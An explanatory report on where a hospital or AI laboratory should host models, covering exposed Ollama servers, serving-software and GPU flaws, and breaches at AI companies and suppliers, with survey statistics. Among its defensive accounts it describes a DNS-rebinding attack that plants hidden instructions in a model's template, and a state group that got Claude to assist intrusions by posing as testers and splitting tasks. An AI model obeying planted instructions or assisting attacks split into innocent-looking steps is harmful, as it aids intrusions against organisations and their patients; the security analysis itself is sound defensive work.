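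Finally, someone has to respond to alarms at any hour. A year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,700 of them, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than five people. The hospital's four IT staff could take turns answering the phone from home, but each would be on call one week in four. SL2 requires a qualified team at all hours and accepts an outside one, which is probably the hospital's only realistic choice.

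### Three ways to run the same model

To keep the comparison fair, suppose the hospital picks a model that anyone may download. It can send each note through an API to a provider that runs the model and returns a letter. It can rent a cloud machine with GPUs, the chips that run most models, and install the model itself. Or it can buy a server and run the model in its own building.

| | Provider's API | Rented GPU machine | Own server room |
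|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds privileged access | Provider's engineers, over the model and servers; hospital's IT staff, over accounts and the letter-writing application | Hospital's IT staff, from the operating system up; provider's engineers, over the hardware and the software that divides it among customers | Hospital's IT staff, and any contractor with remote access |
| Who holds the keys | Provider, for stored data; hospital, for its API keys | Hospital, usually inside the provider's key service | Hospital |
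| Who patches | Provider, except for the hospital's own application and devices | Hospital, for the operating system, GPU driver and model server; provider, for everything beneath | Hospital, for everything |
| Who can switch it off | Hospital, provider, or a government with authority over the provider | Hospital, provider, or a government with authority over the provider | Hospital, or anyone who cuts its power or captures its administrator account |
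| What the hospital must staff | Part of one administrator's time, mostly on accounts and the contract | One person who knows model servers, and a deputy | The same two people, plus cover for hardware, cooling, locks and spare parts |

The staffing row is a rough estimate. It also leaves out the nine foundations, which the hospital needs for its 300 employees in any case. For example, the hospital still has to close a nurse's account when the nurse leaves, even if it uses a provider's API.

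Renting a machine combines many of the disadvantages of cloud and on-premises infrastructure. The hospital has to do almost all the software work of running its own server room, and it still has to trust the provider's engineers. In return, it avoids buying hardware and can stop paying whenever it likes.

With the API, the provider receives the text of every note. Providers often keep requests for a time to look for abuse, so the contract should state how long they keep them and who may read them. It should also state who backs up what, because tasks are easily missed when each party assumes the other is doing them.

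### What each side gets right

RAND prefers that smaller organisations use large, trusted platforms, which supports choosing the cloud. It also prefers that most organisations near SL1 and SL2 use standard login systems without modification, because anything they build themselves is more likely to add weaknesses than to remove them. A standard cloud data centre meets SL2's requirement for guarded premises, while a locked cupboard in a hospital basement may not.

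RAND's advice is about security tools, though, and doesn't settle where the model should run. The hospital could rent its identity provider and email filtering from a large company and still run the model on servers in its basement.

Providers can also do work that a small customer tends to neglect, such as installing an update for thousands of customers at once and keeping staff on duty overnight. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes self-hosted models as operating without the central monitoring, access controls and protection against abuse that hosted services have. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) credits cloud AI services with a high level of security and points to standards such as ISO 27001. Certification to that standard shows that an auditor accepted the provider's way of managing security, which is useful but doesn't show that an attack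 would fail.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues also explain why health organisations hesitate to use the cloud. Regulations typically limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. Running a model locally gives its users direct control over both the model and the data, and reduces exposure to attacks over the network. The review covers 71 studies of AI on phones, vehicles and other small devices, so its findings about particular attacks apply less well to a server room than its point about control. It also lists drawbacks of running models locally, including more maintenance and limits on which models will fit.

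Isolation is the strongest argument for the hospital's own server. The letter-writing model needs to connect only to the patient record system, so IT could leave it with no route to the internet. A thief abroad who stole an administrator's password could not then use it to log in. The hospital would also hold the only keys, know exactly where the notes were, share the machine with nobody, and be able to keep using the model if its internet line failed. These advantages depend on discipline. Giving a contractor a remote connection to fix a fault may end the isolation, and a connection made for one afternoon can easily stay in place for years.

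RAND is warier of the cloud at higher security levels. At SL3, it requires unshared machines and a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud for US government work, and it rules out standard Amazon service. The SL4 requirements include at least a separate room for the laboratory's hardware. RAND suspects that no standard cloud service can meet them, though a more tailored service might.

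These limits matter greatly to a laboratory with secret weights but much less to the hospital, because the weights of a published model need no secrecy. The hospital has to protect its patients' notes, which RAND's levels don't cover, so SL4 is a poor reason for it to reject the cloud.

### Model servers left open to the internet

The best evidence against running a model yourself comes from Ollama, a free program for downloading and running published models. By default it requires no login, which is safe because it accepts requests only from its own computer. But someone who wants to use it from another machine can change one setting, and it will then accept requests from anywhere, still without a login.

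Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine, makes the mistake even easier. Ollama's standard Docker instructions open the program to other computers. The German guide *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) warns that blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help, because Docker routes traffic around it. An administrator could therefore see the block listed in ufw while the server is still public.

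Anyone who finds such a server can run, load, copy or delete its models. The worst result for the hospital may be that a stranger replaces a model without anyone noticing. If the hospital's application selects its model by name and the stranger has put a different model under that name, the application will use the stranger's model to write discharge letters.

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from under 8,000 to 175,000, largely because they measure different things. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost daily internet scans from February 2025 to February 2026. The scans found 152,137 different addresses over the year, but only 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and about a tenth on 90 days or more. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across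 130 Countries* (2026) takes its figure from SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys. That figure is a total of unique servers, so it is more comparable to the yearly count than to the daily ones. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,269 servers with no login in February 2026.

Some of these servers may be decoys that security firms set up to watch attackers. In *Ollama Drama*, Censys reported that over half of the open servers it found were on one Amazon network, and it suspected that many of them weren't real. Xu and colleagues counted only machines that gave a valid Ollama reply, and under 2 per cent of their observations came from Amazon, so decoys of that kind probably inflate their figures much less.

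Outsiders do find real open servers. On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 examined the model lists of 7,675 open servers and found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of them, or 55 per cent. Most of the traces were models with odd names, which outsiders had apparently created to test whether the server would accept their commands. Some had been there since June, so nobody had removed them in five months. On 55 servers, outsiders had tried to reach files of passwords and settings, though Rapid7 couldn't tell whether they succeeded.

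The damage depends on what else the server can reach. SentinelOne and Censys found that nearly half of the open servers advertised that they could call outside tools, for example to run code or query other systems. Rapid7 found models for searching documents on 28 per cent and suspects that many of these connect to internal files. Criminals also resell other people's computing power. The Hacker News describes an operation that scanned for open servers, checked the quality of their answers and sold access at a discount. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models, then uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

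Other AI programs have the same weakness. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) describes a scan by the security company Intruder, which found that many projects ship with the login switched off. The scan also found readable chat histories, API keys in plain text, and more than 90 open systems for building chatbots and agents in government, marketing and finance. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the number of AI tools exposed to the internet grew by more than 60% in nine months, though the number in use surely grew too.

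This evidence counts most heavily against rented GPU machines, and less against server rooms than it seems to. About 43 per cent of the addresses in the study by Xu and colleagues had a registered name that hinted at the owner. Of those, 57 per cent belonged to cloud and hosting companies and only 15 per cent to home internet connections. Many "self-hosted" models therefore run on rented machines, which often have a public address as soon as they start. A server in a hospital basement is usually behind the hospital's firewall, so somebody has to make a further mistake to expose it.

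The scans also can't give a failure rate, because they find only open servers and nobody knows how many others are properly closed. Many of the open ones are probably experiments. In January 2026 about 40 per cent of them listed a 271-megabyte model, which is far too small to write a discharge letter.

The figures on patching are more worrying. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the servers running versions from before the fix. By the end of the study, at most 2.9 per cent had upgraded at the same address. Between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared, though some of those may have come back elsewhere with newer software. Even among the servers that remained, fewer than a tenth had upgraded. The share of old versions fell for most of the flaws, but mainly because new servers came online with newer software. Owners who leave a server open are presumably worse at patching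 than most, so a careful hospital would do better.

### Flaws in serving software and shared chips

A hospital that avoids these mistakes can still be exposed by flaws in the software. According to Cornelißen, Ollama versions before 0.17.1 let strangers read some of the server's memory. In August 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's program for serving models, that let an outsider without an account take control of the server. In November 2025 another security company, Oligo, found that several widely used model servers shared an unsafe way of passing messages between programs, which developers had copied from one project to the next, starting with Meta's code.

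Attackers can sometimes reach a server that has no public address. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia software for AI agents that left an Ollama server on a Windows machine open to other computers. The attack used DNS rebinding.

1. An employee opens a malicious web page.
2. The page's internet name first leads to the attacker's server and then, moments later, to an address inside the employee's own network.
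3. The browser still treats both as the same site, so it lets the page send commands to the local model server.
4. The page rewrites the template that the model uses for every conversation and adds hidden instructions, which stay there until somebody notices.

A hospital can prevent this by putting the model server on a network that staff computers can't reach directly and requiring a login even there.

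Shared GPUs add risks that fall mainly on cloud customers. Providers commonly run several customers' programs on one machine in containers, packages that share an operating system but are meant to be isolated from each other. In July 2025 Wiz published a flaw in the Nvidia toolkit that gives containers access to GPUs. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with full rights over the machine. The helper accepted settings from the container, including one that made it load extra code. A three-line file was enough to take over the machine and everything else running on it.

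The same month, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a program could damage another user's model on a shared Nvidia card. Repeatedly reading certain rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and one flipped bit in a model's weights cut its accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which slowed models by up to 10 per cent in the researchers' tests. In a hospital this would be a patient-safety problem, although a model that inaccurate would probably produce obvious nonsense.

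The hospital can avoid most of this sharing by renting a whole machine. In its own server room, only its own programs share the machines, but the toolkit flaw would still matter if someone downloaded a malicious container. The hospital would also have to install the fix itself. With the API, the provider installs it, probably sooner, but the hospital can't check that it did.

### When the provider fails

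A provider's mistake can affect all its customers at once, however carefully each has set its own permissions. In July 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that Microsoft's services used an undocumented kind of token to act for users, and that an old interface didn't check which customer a token came from. He could therefore have acted as a Global Administrator in almost any organisation's Entra directory, and reading data this way left hardly any trace in the customer's logs. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had abused it.

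Earlier failures by providers did harm their customers. RAND describes how attackers obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge login tokens and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. In 2022 a criminal group broke into the identity provider Okta through one of its contractors, which gave the group a way into 366 companies. The overly broad default roles that security firms found on the big AI platforms are a milder case of the same problem, because customers inherited a weakness they hadn't chosen.

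Moving the model on-premises wouldn't have protected the hospital from most of these. If staff log in to the server through Entra or Okta, whoever controls the login service can get into the server. To be fully independent of the cloud login, the hospital would need its own identity provider, which RAND would advise such a small organisation not to build. A sensible compromise is a local administrator account on the model server that doesn't depend on the cloud login, with its password kept in a safe.

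Providers also have outages. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted a large number of online services for about 15 hours. A hospital could delay discharge letters that long, but it couldn't go without a model that helps to read emergency scans. An outage on the hospital's own infrastructure could easily last longer. If its only server failed at six on a Friday evening and the engineer came at nine on Monday, the hospital would be without the model for 63 hours.

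A government can also put pressure on a provider. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft denies that it stopped providing services to the court. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls in any country. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French data, but said it never had. Few hospitals will face sanctions, but health data laws can make jurisdiction the deciding factor in the choice between cloud and on-premises.

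### Government regions, air-gapped clouds and customer-held keys

Some cloud providers try to answer these objections without requiring customers to run their own servers. A government region is a separate part of a provider's cloud, with its own accounts and network and restrictions on who works there. US citizens on US soil run Amazon's GovCloud. A sovereign cloud applies the same idea to another jurisdiction. In January 2026, Amazon opened one in Germany, staffed by EU residents.

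This kind of separation can limit how far a provider's mistakes spread. Mollema thought the flaw he found probably couldn't be used against Microsoft's national clouds. But a region that runs the same software as the main cloud will have many of the same flaws. A sovereign cloud with an American parent company also does not settle the legal question, because a court may consider who controls the company as well as who works at the site.

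An air-gapped cloud runs on the provider's equipment in the customer's building, with no connection to the provider or the internet. Google sells such a system, which has been able to run its Gemini models since 2025. Google can't remotely read the data, switch the system off or fix faults, so the customer or a local partner has to bring in every update and operate the system. That is too much work for one small hospital, but a health service could run one installation for 40 hospitals, which could then share the staff who run it at night.

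Customer-held keys leave the data in the cloud but give the customer more control over the encryption. There are big differences between the versions.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Provider creates and holds the key | Theft of disks from the data centre | The provider's own staff, or an order to the provider |
| Customer controls the key inside the provider's key service | Many mistakes by the provider's staff; the customer can disable the key | A failure of the key service, or an order to the provider |
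| Key stays on the customer's own device, and the provider sends requests to it | The provider reading stored data without a request that the customer can log and refuse | Anything that happens while the model is using the data |

The limit in the last cell applies to all three arrangements, because a running model needs both the note and its own weights in readable form. Keeping the key on the hospital's own device protects stored notes and old letters but not the letter in progress. Confidential computing, which experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked fourth in importance, is meant to protect that letter too, though chips still offer only limited protection against physical attack.

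Disabling the key doesn't always take effect at once either, because a machine that has already unlocked a disk generally keeps the disk's key in memory until it shuts down. The hospital would also need its key device to work around the clock, because the cloud copy becomes unreadable whenever that device fails. This would bring back some of the on-call duty that the hospital went to the cloud to avoid. A hospital with four IT staff should probably go no further than a key that it controls inside the provider's service.

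### What evidence would decide it

On present evidence, this hospital should probably use a provider's API if the law and the contract allow the notes to leave the building. If they don't, it should buy a server with no route to the internet and pay an outside firm to monitor it at night. The rented GPU machine is the weakest choice unless the hospital hires somebody who knows how to run one. A laboratory with secret weights may reach the opposite conclusion, because it can afford its own staff and because RAND's doubts about the cloud concern such weights.

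Better evidence could change this. The scans count open servers, and the published accounts of provider failures describe individual incidents, so neither shows how likely a hospital is to suffer a breach in a given year. Regulators could estimate this, because hospitals in many countries have to report breaches to them. They would need to record whether each breached system ran in the cloud or on-premises, and how many hospitals using each arrangement had no breach.

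The study would have to be large. Suppose 4 per cent of hospitals a year suffered a serious breach under one arrangement and 2 per cent under the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 1,140 hospitals in each group for a year, or about 230 for five years. The groups might also differ in other ways. Hospitals with their own servers may have older equipment, and those that moved to the cloud may have had better managers. Following the same hospitals before and after a move would reduce that problem.

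Providers could supply two other figures much sooner: how many days they take to install an urgent fix on the servers that run customers' models, and how often, and why, their staff open customers' data. If a provider took 20 days to install urgent fixes, or let hundreds of engineers read requests, the argument for trusting it with patients' notes would be much weaker.

The hospital can also test its readiness in about a week. IT can look up how long the last urgent server update took, restore a backup onto an empty machine, and ask an outsider to check which of the hospital's computers can be reached from the internet. Someone can also ring the on-call number on a Sunday night, and if nobody answers, the hospital isn't ready to run its own server.

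## What breaches and surveys show about the attacker to plan for

A hospital with four IT staff can prepare for a stolen password or a badly configured server, but hardly for an intelligence service. An AI laboratory can afford to prepare for both kinds of threat, but security specialists disagree about how much it should spend on each. Some point out that most known break-ins began with a stolen login, a careless setting or a weak supplier, and conclude that shielded rooms and slow network connections guard against attacks nobody has observed. Others reply that a competent state would hide such attacks. The public evidence comes mainly from published breaches and surveys of businesses, which are better at recording ordinary attackers than states.

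### Breaches at AI companies and their suppliers

In 2023 the security company Wiz discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the researchers had published training data on GitHub with a download link that contained an access token for Microsoft's cloud storage. They could have limited the token to the files they meant to share, but it also opened backups of two employees' workstations, including passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages. The Record reports that Wiz told Microsoft on 22 June and that Microsoft found no exposed customer data. The OECD's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023), a partly machine-written entry in an incident database, dates the exposure to 2020 and mentions a risk that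 somebody could have put malicious code into AI models. A read-only token for one folder, with an expiry date, would have prevented the leak.

Anthropic made two mistakes of this kind in March 2026. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes a misconfigured content management system that left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public. Five days later, a routine software update included the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Neither leak required an attacker. Keeping files private by default would have prevented the first, and an automatic check of each package's contents would have prevented the second.

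The same month, a tampered software package led to a theft from Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI and Anthropic. The package was LiteLLM, a free program that passes requests between applications and models. Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill* reports that hackers stole and auctioned Mercor's data, including biometric records used to verify the experts' identities. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside*, a less reliable source, says that the attack affected thousands of organisations and that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed about 4 terabytes from Mercor. A firm can avoid many tampered packages by installing only versions it has checked and waiting some days before adopting a new one. An alarm on outgoing traffic could also have caught the theft, because sending 4 terabytes takes about nine hours even at 1 gigabit a second.

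The Mercor theft apparently helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware traces the access back through Mercor to LiteLLM. According to uptospeed's summary of a Bloomberg report, the intruders used a contractor's credentials and information they had gathered online. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment, which may be the same incident as the one involving the contractors' API key described earlier. Individual logins tied to approved devices would have made a contractor's credentials much less useful to anyone else. Anthropic could also have changed any addresses and keys that the stolen Mercor files might reveal.

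The fifth case is Hacktron AI's entry into OpenAI's shared code, described earlier, which narrower permissions for each employee would have limited.

### How serious was the entry into Anthropic?

The sixth case is the most disputed. In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days without success before its AI agents got in within 12 hours, through flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic uses. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report adds that staff discussed Anthropic's leading models in those messages.

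Anthropic says that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has seen no sign of anyone else using the flaws. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems.

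Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal in the industry. It presents the entry as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can expose even the most advanced organisations.

Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security services, and three US federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it. Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had applied for a stock market listing hours before the news broke. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI start-up Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thinks Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. Other researchers told The Independent that the incident was a basic failure in third-party software, not a sophisticated AI attack, though such a failure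 can still be serious.

Anthropic has given reassurances about its weights, code and customers, but staff conversations can also reveal research methods. How serious the intrusion was therefore depends largely on what staff had written on Slack, which outsiders can't check.

Anthropic couldn't repair its suppliers' software. It disconnected the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed the repairs. It could have limited what each third-party program was able to read, so that a flaw in a sales tool would not expose personnel records or messages.

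An anonymous US official told the Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China was potentially not far behind. The description is unfair to Cathedral, which has raised $160 million and whose founders include a former Pentagon chief data officer. Still, if agents can find in 12 hours what skilled people missed in several days, a criminal with a modest budget may now be able to carry out attacks that RAND in 2024 expected only from stronger attackers. A laboratory that chose its security level in 2024 should check whether that level still stops the attackers it was meant to stop.

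### States that use ordinary methods

Planning for stolen passwords and planning for state attackers overlap, because states use stolen passwords too. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few.

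The attackers got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms testing defences, and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People approved the main decisions, such as using stolen credentials to move between systems and choosing which data to take. Most of the tools were freely available, including network scanners and password crackers. These details come from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but had a less direct view of the victims' networks.

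Google's threat intelligence staff have also linked one of the largest attacks on AI software in 2026 to North Korean hackers, according to the Center for AI Safety. It was part of the same wave of attacks on shared software as the theft from Mercor.

Phishing-resistant logins and credentials that expire quickly would have hindered the Chinese group as much as they would hinder an ordinary criminal. The two attackers differ mainly in what they do when the simple method fails. A criminal will often look for an easier victim, but a state that wants one particular laboratory's model can try again with an unknown software flaw or a bribe. The basic controls are therefore worth having against both, and only the need for the more expensive ones depends on whether a state is interested.

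### What the surveys measured

IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* contains the best-known figures on AI security. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The 2026 edition covers breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the kinds of products that the findings favour.

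According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five organisations in the study reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Of those, 92 per cent "lacked proper AI access controls". Only 40 per cent of all the organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data.

The 92 per cent means little without the same figure for organisations whose AI was not attacked. About 120 of the 602 organisations (one-fifth) had an AI breach, and about ten of those had proper controls. If 40 per cent of all 602 had controls, then about 4 per cent of the organisations with controls had an AI breach (10 of 241), compared with 30 per cent of those without (110 of 361).

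That would be a very large difference, but the two percentages probably don't measure the same thing. An organisation with weak controls could truthfully report both that it uses them and, after an attack, that it lacked proper ones. People who have just had a breach may also judge their controls harshly. And organisations that neglect AI access probably neglect other security measures too, so access controls may not explain the whole difference. The figures are consistent with access controls helping, but don't show by how much.

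The equivalent figure in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* was 97 per cent, but the fall to 92 per cent is poor evidence of improvement. A percentage based on 120 organisations would have a margin of error of about five points even in a random sample, and IBM's sample isn't random.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) attributes 27 per cent of AI breaches to compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and another 27 per cent to cloud misconfigurations. Joos (2026) reports that whether a company ran an open-source or a proprietary model made almost no difference. Phishing was still the most common first step in breaches of all kinds, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, is less reliable than the figures on causes, since a victim can seldom tell whether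 a criminal used a model to write an email or a program.

IBM also reports that 85 per cent of organisations plan to spend more on security after learning about advanced models' hacking abilities. The figure comes from a follow-up study in May 2026, which 456 of the original 602 organisations answered. Only 356 of those had heard of such models. If the 85 per cent refers to these 356, it amounts to about 300 organisations, or half of the original sample.

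The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has a better sample, which includes businesses that had no breach. The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 randomly selected businesses between August and December 2025 for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The survey leaves out sole traders and, apart from education, the public sector, so a state hospital would not appear in it.

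In that survey, 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had cyber security practices or processes to manage its risks, or about 7 per cent of all businesses. The rate among actual users may be higher, because a firm that is only considering AI has little reason to have such practices yet. But the wording is broad enough that a paragraph in a staff handbook might count. techUK notes that almost half of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. The AI questions are new, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey*, commissioned from IFF Research, covered only selected sectors.

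The answers about ordinary controls are more relevant to the breaches described above. Large businesses (250 or more employees, in DSIT's classification) do much better on these controls than the rest.

| Control | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts administrator rights to specific users | 73% | 96% |
| Requires two-factor authentication somewhere | 47% | 90% |
| Applies security updates within 14 days | 34% | 73% |
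| Has a list of critical assets | 29% | 70% |
| Reviews the risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |

The lowest rates are for supplier reviews, although suppliers were the way in at Mercor, in the Mythos case and in Cathedral's entry into Anthropic. The figures for large businesses come from only 155 firms, so the true rate for supplier reviews could be about eight percentage points higher or lower. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* asked DSIT to state such margins plainly.

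Neither IBM's headline findings nor DSIT's summary gives the share of organisations with a dedicated AI administrator, regular reviews of access to models, or an inventory of models and agents. IBM's study offers only indirect figures. Fewer than half of organisations were actively securing the accounts that programs and agents use, 35 per cent had no AI governance policy, and another 33 per cent were still writing one. Even the 32 per cent with a policy may not enforce it.

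Security vendors also publish readiness indexes, which score organisations on their own answers to a questionnaire. An index deserves less weight than IBM's study if its publisher doesn't explain how it chose the respondents, and less still if the publisher uses low scores to find sales leads. Figures that a vendor measures on its customers' systems don't rely on anyone's opinion. Silverfort, for example, could count privileged machine accounts directly, but its customers are not typical of all companies.

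### What the public record misses

Disclosed breaches over-represent embarrassing mistakes, because a breach becomes public only if somebody notices it and has a reason to talk about it. Security companies gain publicity from reporting an exposed folder or an open server, and extortion groups announce thefts to get paid. A state that has copied a model gains nothing by announcing it, and the laboratory may not know about the theft.

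An invented example shows why the lack of publicly known state thefts is weak evidence that none happened. Suppose that over three years AI companies suffered 20 careless exposures, each with a 60 per cent chance of becoming public, and ten thefts by states, each with a 5 per cent chance. The public would learn of about 12 exposures, and there would be a 60 per cent chance that it learned of no state thefts. Someone who initially thought ten state thefts and none equally likely should, after seeing none reported, still put the chance of ten at about 37 per cent.

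Victims miss even intrusions that nobody tries to hide. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies during tests. Neither Anthropic nor the targets had noticed until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although the law firm Lowenstein Sandler dates the earliest incident to April. Microsoft's storage link stayed open for about three years.

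Surveys can also miss attacks that victims haven't detected. DSIT warns that hidden attacks may make its figures too low, and IBM studies only organisations that know they were breached. Even among British businesses that identified a breach or attack, only 40 per cent reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business.

Survey answers are also self-assessments, usually by the person responsible for security, who may not know the true position or may not want to admit it. In DSIT's report, for example, 24 per cent of businesses said they had controls in all five areas of the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, but only 2 per cent said they held the version of the certificate that includes an outside technical assessment. Some of the others surely have the controls and see no need for a certificate, but nobody has checked whether they do.

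### The five views against the record

Each of the five views leads to different expectations about what the record should contain.

| View | What to expect if it is right | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Extend administrator roles | Most breaches come from loose permissions and settings | Microsoft's token, Anthropic's public files, and the causes in IBM's study |
| Limit each employee's access | One account opens far more than its owner needs | The route into OpenAI's shared code; the insider cases at Google and OpenAI |
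| Protect weights more strictly | Thefts of weights are rare but permanent | No known theft of weights in the six breaches; Meta's LLaMA leak in 2023 |
| Rely on hardware and buildings | Successful state thefts stay hidden | No confirmed state theft of a leading model |
| Treat agents as privileged accounts | Attackers misuse agents and the accounts they run on | Prompt injection among the costliest AI incidents in IBM's study |

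The first view fits the record best, and the second fits nearly as well. But three of the six breaches came through suppliers, and well-defined roles inside a company don't fix flaws in a supplier's software. Such roles limit the damage only if the company treats each supplier's program as a separate account with narrow permissions. None of the five views puts suppliers first, though supporters of the first view could most easily account for them.

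The fourth view also fits the record, but only because almost any record would fit it. It predicts that attacks will go unreported, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as what intelligence agencies know or attempts to defeat the hardware in testing. The third view has less of this problem because it depends less on how often thefts happen than on how much harm each one does.

Suppose the theft of its best model would cost a laboratory $500 million in lost business, and that stricter controls cost $25 million a year and halve the chance of theft. The controls pay for themselves if the chance of theft without them is above 10 per cent a year. The $500 million leaves out any harm the thief could do to other people with the model, and counting that harm would lower the threshold. Public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20. A 300-person firm running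 a published model doesn't face this loss, so it can plan for phishing, careless settings and weak suppliers with much more confidence.

### What rules, tests and audits could add

Better disclosure rules would reduce the bias towards embarrassing mistakes. California's SB 53 doesn't require laboratories to report most thefts of weights. A more informative rule would require them to report any theft of weights, code or research notes to a government body in confidence, stating how the thief got in, how long the company took to notice and which controls were in place. The body could then publish totals without names. Laboratories should also have a deadline for telling victims. The Record reports that one of the organisations affected by Anthropic's July incidents had still heard nothing from the company when it published its account. Thefts that laboratories fail to notice would still go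 unreported.

Independent intrusion tests don't depend on anyone noticing a past attack. Only 13 per cent of British businesses had a penetration test in the year before DSIT's survey, and the results can't be combined because each test has its own scope. A regulator could instead give the same testers the same starting point at ten laboratories, such as one ordinary employee's login, and measure how long they take to reach research notes and how long each laboratory takes to notice them. If the testers reached the notes at eight of the ten, the success rate against similar laboratories would probably lie between 44 and 97 per cent. That range is wide, but it would be the first measured rate of its kind, and the tests would cost far less than imitating a state's largest operations.

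The results are useful only if the starting conditions are reported with them. In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* describes how social media users took the remark out of context. The public can't judge the NSA's defences from the remark without knowing what access the model had at the start.

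Audits would correct the survey figures. An auditor could visit 100 of the businesses that say they restrict administrator rights and ask each for a list of everyone who holds them. If 30 did not restrict them, the true rate would be about 51 per cent, not the 73 per cent reported. For AI, the auditor would ask for the register of models and agents, the names of those who can change each one, and the date of the last review.

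Auditors need checking as well. Tom's Hardware repeats an allegation that LiteLLM relied on fake security credentials from an outside provider. If true, a customer who had asked LiteLLM for proof of its security would have received worthless evidence. A regulator could guard against this by choosing the auditor itself and having a second auditor repeat a few audit visits.
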